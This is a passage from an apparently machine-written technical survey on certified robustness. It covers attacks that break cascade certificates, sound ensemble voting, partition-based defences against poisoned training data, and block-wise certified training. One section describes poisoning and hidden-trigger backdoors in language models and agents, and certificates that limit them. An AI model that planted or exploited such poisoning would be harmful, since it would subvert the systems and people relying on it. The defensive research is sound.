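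This cascade certifies every input on the line except 0.5. No sound verifier could do that for a classifier that uses both labels, because inputs close to the point where the label changes can't be certified.

### The attack on cascades

Mangal and colleagues then checked how often this happens in real cascades. They wrote an attack for 15 cascades of two to seven networks each, built from the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had released.

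Suppose the cascade certifies an image as "stop". The attack searches within the budget for an altered image on which some member certifies a different label and no earlier member certifies anything. It can skip most members that answer "stop" on the original image. If such a member certified another label on the altered image, its certificate would also cover the original, which is within the same distance, and this would contradict its answer of "stop" there. The last member is an exception, because in Mangal and colleagues' version of the cascade it decides whenever no member can certify. The attacker can therefore also look for an altered image on which no earlier member certifies and the last one is wrong.

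Because running a verifier at every step of the search would be slow, the attack uses the members' scores instead. It widens the top score's lead in the member meant to decide and narrows that lead in the earlier members. The table gives five of the 15 results.

| Data and budget | Network | Certified accuracy claimed by the cascade | Attacked accuracy of the cascade | Certified accuracy of its best member |
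|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small, exact bounds in training | 96.33% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 96.07% | 17.51% | 94.94% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 65.50% | 9.65% | 58.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 64.87% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 20.83% | 17.15% | 16.04% |

On the worst MNIST cascades, the attack succeeded on more than 88% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and claimed to certify. The second row is the small MNIST cascade whose certified error seemed to fall to 3.13%. Mangal and colleagues measured a slightly lower claimed accuracy for it than Wong and colleagues had reported. Under attack, the cascade's accuracy is 17.51%, while its best member alone has a sound certificate for 94.94% of the test images.

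An ensemble's true robust accuracy can't exceed its attacked accuracy. So if a cascade's attacked accuracy is below the certified accuracy of one of its members, the cascade must be less robust than that member. This holds for seven of the 15 cascades in Mangal and colleagues' results, all seven on MNIST, although they write that it is "almost always" the case. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's attacked accuracy was between one and seven points above the certified accuracy of its best member. Those cascades may be more robust than their members, but a better attack might still lower their attacked accuracy. On one MNIST cascade, running the real verifier inside the attack lowered attacked accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%.

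The attack broke some claimed certificates in all 15 cascades, across both datasets, so the published certified accuracies for cascades are not valid.

### A vote that is sound

Mangal and colleagues also offer a replacement that still treats each member as a sealed unit. Every member gets a weight, and the label with the most weight behind it wins. Write $V_{\text{cert}}(c)$ for the total weight of the members that certify label $c$, and $V_{\text{uncert}}$ for the total weight of the members that certify nothing. The ensemble claims a certificate for the winning label $c$ only if

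$$V_{\text{cert}}(c) > V_{\text{uncert}} + V_{\text{cert}}(j) \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

On any altered image within the budget, each certified member still predicts the label it certified, so only the uncertified members can change their predictions. In the worst case, they all switch to the same rival $j$, and by the inequality $c$ still wins.

For example, take five traffic sign classifiers with equal weights. Three certify "stop", one certifies "yield", and one answers "stop" without a certificate. The ensemble certifies "stop" because the three certified "stop" votes outnumber the one certified "yield" vote plus the one uncertified vote. If one of the three loses its certificate, the comparison becomes 2 against 1 + 2, and the ensemble can no longer certify "stop", although four of its five members still answer "stop". For the classifiers A and B from the counterexample,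 the comparison at the input 0 is 1 against 1, so the rule correctly gives no certificate.

A majority vote can certify more images than any of its members if different majorities certify different images. Mangal and colleagues imagine three classifiers and 100 test images. The first classifier is correct and certified on images 1–50, the second on images 26–75, and the third on images 1–25 and 51–75. Each has a certified accuracy of 50%, but two of the three certify the right label on each of the first 75 images, so the vote reaches 75%. That is the most a vote of three such classifiers can achieve, because each image needs two certificates and the classifiers provide only 150 in total. If all three had certified the same 50 images, the vote would have stayed at 50%. A vote among classifiers whose certified images hardly overlap would certify almost none.

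No vote in Mangal and colleagues' experiments certified more images than its best member. The networks in Wong and colleagues' cascades are particularly unsuited to voting, because each trained only on images that the earlier ones could not certify. An equal vote among the small MNIST networks certified 9.29% of the test images, compared with 94.94% for the best of them. When an algorithm chose the weights, it typically gave over 99% of the weight to one network, effectively discarding the others.

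They also trained new ensembles of three networks, each on the full training set and with different random choices. The equal vote scored slightly below the best member on MNIST (94.46% against 94.94% at the 0.1 budget) and further below it on CIFAR-10 (43.48% against 46.43% at 2/255). They blame a lack of diversity, but that can't be the whole explanation on CIFAR-10, where a cascade of the same three networks claimed 55.49%. At least one member therefore certified the right label on at least that share of images. On at least 12% of the images, exactly one member did, and one certificate isn't enough in a vote of three. Mangal and colleagues leave open how to train members with the right overlap.

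A developer can avoid the problem by averaging the members' scores and verifying the whole ensemble as one large network. This is sound, but the verifier must then analyse every member's weights together, which splitting up the system was meant to avoid.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Voting is better suited to defending against poisoned training data, because a poisoned example reaches only one classifier if each trains on a separate part of the data.

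*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this into a certificate that requires no neural network verifier. The attacker can insert or delete a limited number of training examples, with any content and any labels. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The developer first splits the data into $k$ shares. A fixed formula computes a number from each example's content (for images, the sum of the pixel values), and the remainder after dividing by $k$ determines the share. An example's share must not depend on the other examples. If the developer assigned examples to shares in turn, following file order, one insertion near the top could move every later example to a different share and change every classifier. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each share and fix the random seeds. A classifier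 whose share the attacker has not touched is then identical to the one that would have been trained without the attack.

Suppose 50 sign classifiers vote on a photograph: 30 for "stop", 18 for "yield" and 2 for "speed limit". Each change to the training data can affect at most one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches from "stop" to "yield", which narrows the 12-vote gap by two. After six changes, the vote could be tied at 24 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered label, so "stop" (label 1) would still beat "yield" (label 2). A seventh change could make it 23 to 25, so the certificate for this photograph is six changes.

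If "yield" had the lower number, it would win the tie, and the certificate would be only five. In general, if label $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of changes that provably cannot alter the result is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{j \neq c}\left(n_j + [\,j < c\,]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $[\,j < c\,]$ is 1 if label $j$ has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets round down. In the example this gives $(30 - 18)/2 = 6$, or $(30 - 19)/2 = 5.5$, rounded down to 5, when "yield" wins ties.

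The derivation uses no property of the networks and assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the classifier it reaches. The guarantee still holds because the attacker has too few examples to control enough classifiers to change the result. An attacker who knows the formula can choose which classifier each poisoned example reaches, but the count already allows for the worst choice. The same 30 votes for "stop" give no guarantee against an altered photograph, because the photograph goes to all 50 classifiers and could in principle change every vote.

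Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate also covers triggers, such as the yellow sticky note in Berghoff and colleagues' example, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. If classifiers trained on clean data would still classify the stop sign with the note as "stop" by a margin of 12 votes, the attacker needs more than five or six changes to the training data to make the note work.

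### The cost of splitting the data

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of classifiers, so a large certificate needs many classifiers, each trained on little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

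| Data | Training images | Classifiers | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
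| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST, with 3,000 classifiers, each one learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but their vote is right on 93% of the test images. For half of the test images, the vote can withstand 509 changes to the training set. This works because handwritten digits are easy to classify. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate covers nine changes, or fewer than one in 5,000 training images, and increasing the number of classifiers from 50 to 250 reduces both the certificate and the vote's accuracy.

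The method does worse on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi tested it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.53% of the test images correctly, a vote of three networks 35.92%, and a vote of 16 networks 18.29%. A vote of three can certify one change at most, so the developer would lose almost 17 points of accuracy for protection against a single inserted photograph. Some of the loss may come from the size of the networks, because Wang and Feizi made them narrower in larger ensembles to save computation. This shortened training to 2.9 hours for all 16 networks, compared with 5.3 hours for the single one, but labelling the 50,000 test images took up to eight times as long.

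The loss is much smaller if the attacker can only change labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every classifier can learn from all of them, as long as it sees only its own share of the labels. Levine and Feizi trained one shared network to extract features from the unlabelled images, then trained each classifier on top of it. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the vote was right on 89.02% of the test images, and for half of the images it could withstand 392 flipped labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) generalises the idea to networks of linked records, where the attacker may alter links as well as labels. Its scheme splits whatever the attacker might have poisoned into independent shares and treats the data known to be clean separately.

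### Overlapping shares and a possible limit

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get larger certificates by letting the shares overlap. The proof still works without full separation because the overlap follows a fixed plan, so the developer knows which classifiers each example can reach.

Suppose there are 100 classifiers instead of 50, and each small part of the data goes to two of them. Each classifier still trains on a fiftieth of the data, and each example still reaches a fiftieth of the classifiers, but the developer can now look at how the two classifiers that share a part vote. If one votes for "stop" and the other already votes for "yield", a poisoned example in that part can add only one vote for "yield". The gap then narrows by at most two votes out of 100, compared with two out of 50 before.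 To compute the certificate, the developer calculates the most damage an attacker could do through each part and assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging parts.

This raised the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, at the same accuracy on clean data. It takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 gain, from 46.44% to 50.31% at ten changes, came from training 1,600 classifiers instead of 50.

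There may be a limit to how much poisoning any voting scheme can tolerate. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best learning method for a task needs at least $n$ clean examples to answer accurately, no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than some constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. Roughly, beyond that point any sample large enough to learn from probably contains some poison. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is in the region of 50 poisoned examples. They prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one in which each class forms a round cloud of points, but not in general.

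If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find classifiers that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on randomly altered copies of each image. At similar accuracy, the number of changes that the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs. They also trained for longer, with a different learning rate and batch size, so the altered copies may not explain the whole improvement.

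### Certificates inside the vote

Assuming that one poisoned example can control a whole classifier simplifies the proof, but is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates, for each classifier, how many labels in its share of the training data an attacker would have to flip to change its vote to each other label. It then finds the fewest flips across all the classifiers that would change the overall result.

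Suppose ten classifiers vote seven to three for "stop" over "yield", and "stop" wins ties. The attacker has to change three votes from "stop" to "yield". Under the old assumption, that one flipped label can change a classifier's vote, the attacker needs three flips, so the certificate covers two. If each classifier provably withstands 39 flips, the attacker needs at least 3 × 40 = 120, so the certificate covers 119.

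Composing the individual classifiers' certificates changes how finely a developer should split the data. On CIFAR-10, ten classifiers with their own certificates could withstand up to 26.5% more flipped labels, for the median test image, than 1,000 classifiers without them. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues found that larger blocks gave more certificates with BBPoly.

The individual classifiers are difficult to certify. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact method applies to idealised networks of infinite width, whose training is mathematically equivalent to training a simpler kind of model. For ordinary networks, they report that an exact certificate by Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) is practical only for a few hundred training examples, and that a method by Sosnin and colleagues (2025), which bounds every parameter during training, can give useless bounds after a few steps. The result also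 covers only flipped labels, not inserted images.

### Votes on words

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the vote to language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each model trains on its own share of the data, and the models vote on every token.

A phrase is only guaranteed up to the smallest certificate of any token in it, because each token's certificate holds only if the earlier text is unchanged. Suppose the models write "transfer 30 pounds", and the vote on "transfer" can withstand 10 changes to the training data while the vote on "30" can withstand 200. With 11 changes an attacker might replace "transfer", and the certificate for "30" then no longer applies. This is the assume-guarantee problem again, with the earlier tokens as the interface.

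Requiring every token to stay the same is also stricter than most users need. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose ten models vote on an amount, with five votes for "30", four for "40" and one for "9000". Changing one vote could make "40" win, but making "9000" win takes three changes, because it has to overtake both other amounts (leaving three votes each for "30" and "40" and four for "9000"). With tens of thousands of possible tokens, the two kinds of certificate can differ widely.

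One set of experiments certified that an attacker who changed up to 0.5% of the training data could not redirect an AI agent's calls to outside software. In tests with actual attacks that planted hidden triggers, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is speed, since every model has to run for every token. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the data that the developer split among the models. If all the models start from the same pretrained model, poison in its pretraining data reaches all of them.

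## Experiments with networks trained one block at a time

Block-by-block training helps with certification only if it makes the bounds at the interfaces between blocks smaller or easier to prove without losing too much accuracy. Most experiments measure how well the finished network withstands attacks, which is a weaker test. Block-by-block training does fairly well on this test, although the best results come from a method that trains some of the blocks together. The best-known layer-by-layer method for certified robustness dates from 2020, and end-to-end methods have since surpassed it.

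### Cascade learning

Block-by-block training with temporary output layers and frozen blocks is usually called cascade learning. It is unrelated to the cascades of complete classifiers that Wong and colleagues built. The main attraction of cascade learning is that it needs less memory, because the computer only has to hold the parameters, gradients and intermediate values of one block at a time.

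The drawback is that the temporary loss favours features from which a single simple layer can predict the label, while the finished network needs features that later blocks can build on. In the sign classifier, for example, the first block might learn to detect colour, which separates stop signs from speed limit signs quite well, and discard the fine edges that a later block would need to read the digits. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch objective inconsistency and gives it as the reason plain cascade learning performs worse than end-to-end training.

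Robustness has the same problem. Suppose the first block outputs two features and the temporary layer reads only their sum. A change to the photograph that raises one feature by 5 and lowers the other by 5 leaves the temporary score unchanged, so the block appears robust, but if the second block computes the difference between the two features, its result changes by 10.

It isn't obvious which block is at fault here. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* discusses a measure by Bhagoji and colleagues that scores a network's early layers by how far two images must change before those layers give identical outputs for both. Early layers that always give different outputs for different images count as perfectly robust on this measure, because later layers could in principle undo any bad choice of features. The first block in the example might pass this test easily, which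 would place the fault in the second block.

End-to-end training doesn't control the interfaces between blocks either. According to *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), networks that resist small changes to their inputs can be highly susceptible to small changes in their hidden-layer values. Some of those hidden changes may be impossible to produce by altering an input image, but a contract for the second half of the network still has to cover all of them that fall within its budget.

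### FedProphet's condition on every block

FedProphet is a method for adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training image and trains on the altered version. It is for federated learning, where many phones or other small devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Adversarial training works better with large networks, which often don't fit in a small device's memory. Tang and colleagues therefore cut the network into blocks that do fit and train them as a cascade.

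The experiments start from a condition under which robust blocks make a robust network. This condition uses the same chain of budgets as before, except that the last block must keep the rise in the true loss below a limit $c$, instead of limiting the change in the scores. The whole network's loss then rises by less than $c$ for any change to the image within the original budget.

A limit on the loss can still guarantee that the predicted label doesn't change. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a loss below 0.69 means the correct label has more than half the probability. If the loss on the unaltered image is 0.3 and can rise by at most 0.2, it stays below 0.69 and the predicted label can't change.

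To meet the condition, Tang and colleagues limit the changes in each block's output indirectly, through the temporary loss. They rejected training each block directly to keep these changes small because the device would have to store the intermediate values for both the original and the altered images, which is equivalent to doubling the batch size.

### From a loss to a bound on the output

The indirect method relies on strong convexity. A loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ if it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as the parabola $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2$, where $d$ is the distance moved. Moving the block's output far therefore raises the loss a lot, so if no permitted change to the block's input raises the loss much, the output can't have moved far.

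Let $g$ be the length of the loss's gradient at the block's normal output, $c$ the most that the loss can rise, and $d$ the distance that the output moves. The gradient might point in a helpful direction, so the loss could fall at first by up to $g$ per unit of distance. Strong convexity therefore guarantees a rise of at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2 - g\,d$. Since the rise is at most $c$,

$$\frac{\mu}{2}d^2 - g\,d \le c, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad d \le \frac{g}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu} + \frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}.$$

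With $\mu = 1$, $g = 0.1$ and $c = 0.02$, the bound is

$$0.1 + \sqrt{0.04 + 0.01} \approx 0.32.$$

The next block would then need to be robust to changes of up to 0.32 in its input.

A linear temporary output layer followed by cross-entropy gives a loss that is convex but not strongly convex. The loss stays the same however far the features move in a direction that doesn't affect the layer's scores, like the change of +5 and −5 above. Such directions are common, and a linear layer that turns 1,000 features into ten scores has at least 990 independent ones.

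Tang and colleagues fix this by adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times the squared length of the block's output to the loss. If the two features in the example move from 1 and 1 to 6 and −4, their squared length goes from 2 to 52, so the loss rises by $25\mu$. The loss now curves upwards in every direction, so the lemma applies.

However, the value of $\mu$ matters a great deal. The main experiments use $\mu = 10^{-5}$, where the same move raises the loss by only 0.00025. With the worked example's gradient and loss rise, the lemma's bound grows from 0.32 to about 20,000. Larger values of $\mu$ would give tighter bounds, but Tang and colleagues found that values of $10^{-4}$ or more interfered with training and could make it diverge.

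Raising $\mu$ from zero to $10^{-5}$ improved attacked accuracy only slightly. Tang and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy is already strongly convex around most inputs, so a small extra term makes little difference. But cross-entropy can't be strongly convex in the directions that the linear layer ignores, because it doesn't change along them. It seems more likely that the network's robustness comes mainly from attacking each block during training and that the lemma explains little of it.

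### Why the lemma gives no certificate

The lemma is correct, but it requires the largest possible rise in the loss, which FedProphet only estimates by attacking the block. If the attack raises the loss by 0.02 but the true maximum rise is 0.5, the correct bound in the worked example is about 1.1, not 0.32, and every later budget in the chain is too small.

A verifier could prove a limit on how much the loss rises for one block and one image. But verifiers that use bound propagation compute ranges for the block's outputs before bounding the loss. Those ranges would give the next block's budget directly, so the lemma would be unnecessary.

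Tang and colleagues test the finished network only with attacks and certify nothing. They also train the blocks with smaller budgets than their own condition requires, because the full budgets could badly reduce accuracy or stop training from converging. After freezing a block, FedProphet collects the largest changes that attacks produced in the block's output, averages them and multiplies the average by a scaling factor, which may start at about 0.3. During training, it raises this factor by 0.1 if accuracy under attack has fallen too far behind ordinary accuracy, compared with the previous block, and lowers it by 0.1 if the balance has shifted the other way.

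The chain proof requires each block's training budget to be an upper bound, but the budgets were only about a third of an average. The proof would therefore not apply to the finished network even if every block were perfectly robust within its budget.

### FedProphet under attack

Tang and colleagues tested the method on two standard image classifiers, training VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet34 on Caltech-256, which has larger photographs in 256 classes. They split each network into seven blocks and simulated 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round of training. Most of the images on each device came from about a fifth of the classes.

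Training end-to-end takes 302 MB of memory for VGG16 and 1,130 MB for ResNet34. FedProphet reduced the minimum by 80%, to about 60 MB and 224 MB. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and on images attacked with a budget of 8/255. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in 20 small steps that raise the loss while staying within the budget.

| Training | Minimum memory | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attacked | Caltech-256 accuracy | Caltech-256 attacked |
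|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, end-to-end | 100% | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
| Small network, end-to-end | 20% | 66.57% | 54.33% | 25.64% | 13.49% |
| FedProphet, even mix of devices | 20% | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| FedProphet, mostly weaker devices | 20% | 76.47% | 59.51% | 43.39% | 14.93% |
| FedProphet, strictly one block at a time | 20% | 71.66% | 57.18% | 14.67% | 7.93% |

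On CIFAR-10, FedProphet's accuracy is two or three points lower than end-to-end training's on clean images and higher by about as much under attack. The gain may partly reflect longer training, since FedProphet allows up to 500 rounds for each of the seven blocks, while the end-to-end network had 500 rounds in total. On Caltech-256, FedProphet matches end-to-end training when the devices are an even mix, but its accuracy under attack is almost five points lower when most of them are weak.

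The last row is the most informative for modular training. Normally in FedProphet, a device with spare memory and computing power trains several consecutive blocks together, with the temporary layer attached after the last of them. When Tang and colleagues made every device train only one block at a time, accuracy on Caltech-256 fell from 45% to under 15%. A small network trained end-to-end in the same amount of memory did better on both measures. The good results in the table therefore depend on training some of the network jointly.

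Tang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to hope that robust blocks would need less joint training. They prove a bound on the difference between the gradients of a block's temporary loss and the true loss, and the bound shrinks as both losses become less sensitive to changes at the interface. If neither loss changes much with the block's output, both gradients are close to zero and therefore close to each other. But two tiny gradients can point in opposite directions, in which case training on one would make the other loss worse. The proof also uses a step at the interface without checking that it fits within the budget. Tang and colleagues say that accuracy under attack on Caltech-256 was too low for this effect to help much.

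Another experiment removed the automatic adjustment of budgets. On Caltech-256 with an even mix of devices, ordinary accuracy rose to 59.99%, well above the end-to-end network's, while accuracy under attack fell to 10.80%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered accuracy under attack by about two points and raised ordinary accuracy by one point. The size of the budgets at the interfaces therefore controls much of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even though nobody has proved that the budgets hold.

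FedProphet was about twice as fast as end-to-end training on CIFAR-10 and eight to eleven times as fast on Caltech-256, mostly because the end-to-end version had to keep moving data between memory and storage. *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning Through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies* (Man et al., 2025) reports a similar speed-up of three to ten times, with competitive robustness, for a method that lets modules compute in parallel. These are good reasons to train in blocks if memory or time is short, but they are not evidence about whether the blocks are easier to verify.

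### Local and forward-only training

Unlike cascade learning, some methods train every layer at once, each on its own local signal. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) tests whether this affects robustness. Most of the networks tested were spiking networks, which pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values, but some were ordinary ones.

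In the most local method tested, each layer has a fixed random matrix that turns its output into scores, and the layer learns to make those scores match the label. This resembles cascade learning, except that the temporary output layer never learns and no layer is frozen. This method was the least accurate of those tested. An ordinary LeNet-5-type network trained this way reached 64.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.41% for end-to-end training.

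The locally trained networks seemed more robust at first, but the attacks used the same random matrices as the training, so they didn't follow the direction in which the finished network was most vulnerable. Lin and Sengupta then copied the trained weights into a network that computes its gradients in the usual way and used those gradients to attack. The new attacks were much stronger, and Lin and Sengupta conclude that misleading gradients caused most of the apparent robustness. Even these attacks used at most three steps, which is fairly weak by current standards, so the networks may be more vulnerable than the results suggest.

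To check the explanation, Lin and Sengupta replaced the true weights in the attack's error signal with random matrices, one layer at a time. The attack got weaker with each replacement. This weakening shouldn't affect FedProphet's results, because its finished network contains no random matrices and an attacker can compute the true gradient through all seven blocks.

Forward-only training avoids sending errors backwards through the network. In the best-known version, the forward-forward algorithm, each layer learns to respond strongly to correctly labelled examples and weakly to wrongly labelled ones. *The Price of Locality* (2026) compares its accuracy, but not its robustness, with that of other methods. End-to-end training was the most accurate at every depth. Methods that give each layer its own supervised loss were moderately less accurate, and forward-forward methods were much less accurate.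 Letting groups of layers share a training signal recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy, which is consistent with FedProphet's results when some devices train several blocks together.

### Attacks inside a bounded region

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, trained networks to be easy to certify, which none of the methods above does. They used a layer-by-layer method called convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT).

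For each training image and budget, a verifier computes a region guaranteed to contain every value a hidden layer can take. The attack then searches this region, rather than altered images, for a point that the rest of the network misclassifies. Training teaches the later layers to classify that point correctly. The region also contains points that no image can produce. These matter too because the verifier has to rule them out before it can certify anything.

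The small module from the section on proofs shows why this helps. Its outputs lay in the box $y_1 \in [1.2, 1.8]$, $y_2 \in [0, 0.2]$, although the corner $(1.2, 0.2)$ could never occur. Suppose the next module computes $y_1 - y_2$ and labels the image "stop" if the result is above 1.1. The true result is never below 1.2, so the label is robust. But the result at the impossible corner would be 1.0, so a verifier that uses the box can't certify the label. An attack on images would never find a problem. An attack inside the box finds the corner, and training might then change the second module to $y_1 - 0.4y_2$. This gives 1.12 at the corner, so the verifier can certify "stop".

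COLT uses zonotopes, which are tighter than boxes. A zonotope describes each coordinate as a weighted sum of shared variables, which preserves some of the relations between coordinates. It can represent the tilted square from the rotation example exactly, whereas a box around the square also includes points outside it.

The training moves through the network one layer at a time. In their version of the procedure, Fan and Li (2020, *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*) freeze the layer where the attack applies, train the rest of the network, and then move on to the next layer. Freezing keeps the attacked region from shifting while the later layers learn to handle it. Unlike cascade learning, this needs no temporary output layers, because the layers after the frozen part still train on the final loss. A verifier still has to check the finished network.

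On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, Balunovic and Vechev reached 78.4% accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy with COLT. The best competing results at the time were 71.5% and 54.0%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got 80.0% and 58.6% when they ran COLT themselves in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*. They then added a loss term that keeps predictions stable around misclassified training images, which raised certified accuracy to 62.8% but lowered accuracy to 77.7%.

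### How much the hidden attacks contribute

Fan and Li's method, AdvIBP, trains on two losses at once, one from an attacked image and one from the worst case that interval arithmetic allows. The true worst-case loss lies between them, so reducing both should reduce it too. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, AdvIBP gives priority to one loss and removes the conflicting part of the other's gradient.

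Fan and Li used this method to test what attacks on hidden layers add. They measured certified error after attacking only the input, and again after moving the attack to each later layer in turn. The hidden attacks helped, with most of the improvement in the first two layers, but attacks on the input alone already gave competitive results. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on the proved bound, and less from working through the network layer by layer. But this evidence is about AdvIBP, and COLT may depend more on its hidden attacks because it doesn't train directly on such a bound.

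They also noticed that bad points in hidden regions are easy to find when the regions are loose. Training on those points doesn't necessarily tighten the regions, so they prefer to reduce the interval bound explicitly.

At 8/255, AdvIBP's largest network had a certified accuracy of 33.4%, against 27.5% for COLT. At 2/255, it had 48.3%, against COLT's 60.5%. AdvIBP's lead at 8/255 is more notable because its figures come from plain interval arithmetic, while COLT used a more precise verifier. But AdvIBP's training also included a layer-by-layer stage, so this result doesn't show that purely end-to-end training works better.

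### Certified training in 2026

The best current methods train the whole network at once on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) builds on one of these methods, CC-IBP. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.6 under attack, but interval arithmetic can only guarantee a lead of −1.0. With 10% of the weight on the interval bound, CC-IBP trains the network as if the lead were $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.44$. The mixture is not a proved bound, so a precise verifier produces the certificates after training.

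Loose interval bounds work better in training than tighter ones, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. Citing earlier work, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on the loose bounds also changes the network so that interval arithmetic loses less precision from layer to layer. The chain of budgets needs tight bounds from layer to layer, and here end-to-end training provides them.

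De Palma's addition, CC-Dist, first trains a "teacher" network on attacks alone. The "student", which is the network to be certified, then learns to keep its last hidden features close to the teacher's features for the unaltered image when its own input changes within the budget. This sets a target for one interface, but all the layers still train together.

The table compares certified results on CIFAR-10. The COLT figures are the originals, with those for 8/255 as Fan and Li list them.

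| Method | Accuracy at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT, 2020 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| COLT with Xu and colleagues' extra term, 2020 | 77.7% | 62.8% | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| AdvIBP, largest network, 2020 | 59.4% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 33.4% |
| CC-IBP, as rerun by De Palma | 79.8% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |

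At the small budget, the best layer-by-layer result from 2020 is less than two points behind CC-Dist in certified accuracy and about four points behind in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the difference is over five points. Some of the small-budget difference probably comes from larger networks and better verifiers, so repeating COLT's training with current tools would be worthwhile.

CC-Dist was the best method for ReLU networks when De Palma published it in February 2026, but it is no longer clearly the best. The ordinary-width networks from the 2026 verification competition have slightly higher certified accuracies at both budgets, although they were verified with a longer time limit per image. Melis and colleagues also report new best results on several benchmarks. Their student learns from the teacher's final scores instead of its hidden features, which improved certified accuracy by up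 to 5.4 percentage points in a like-for-like comparison. Training a network to match a target at its final output therefore seems to help more than matching features at an interface, although both help. De Palma also reports that networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 do better than any of these ReLU networks at 8/255.

De Palma's comparison of teachers and students also shows that attacked accuracy is a poor guide to certified accuracy. At 2/255, one teacher had an attacked accuracy of 73.26%, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Its student had an attacked accuracy of 70.71% and a certified accuracy of 64.4%. At 8/255, the teacher had an attacked accuracy of 41.62% and no certificates. Like the teachers, FedProphet's blocks are trained on attacks, without proved bounds, so a verifier would probably certify very few images for its CIFAR-10 network,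 even though the network classifies about 59% correctly under attack.

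## Case studies of neural components in control systems

Researchers have derived guarantees for whole control systems from guarantees for their parts. In these systems, a neural network steers a car or reports an aircraft's position. The researchers divide each system into the stages of its task, or into the network and the machinery that acts on its output. None of the block-by-block methods derived a guarantee for a whole network from guarantees for its blocks.

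### A racing car on five kinds of track

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated F1/10, a model racing car that has to complete a track without hitting the walls. The car's LiDAR sensor measures the distance to the nearest wall along a fan of laser rays. The real sensor has 1,081 rays, but the simulation has 21 because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with their number. Neural networks set the steering angle ten times a second, and the car travels at up to 2.4 metres per second.

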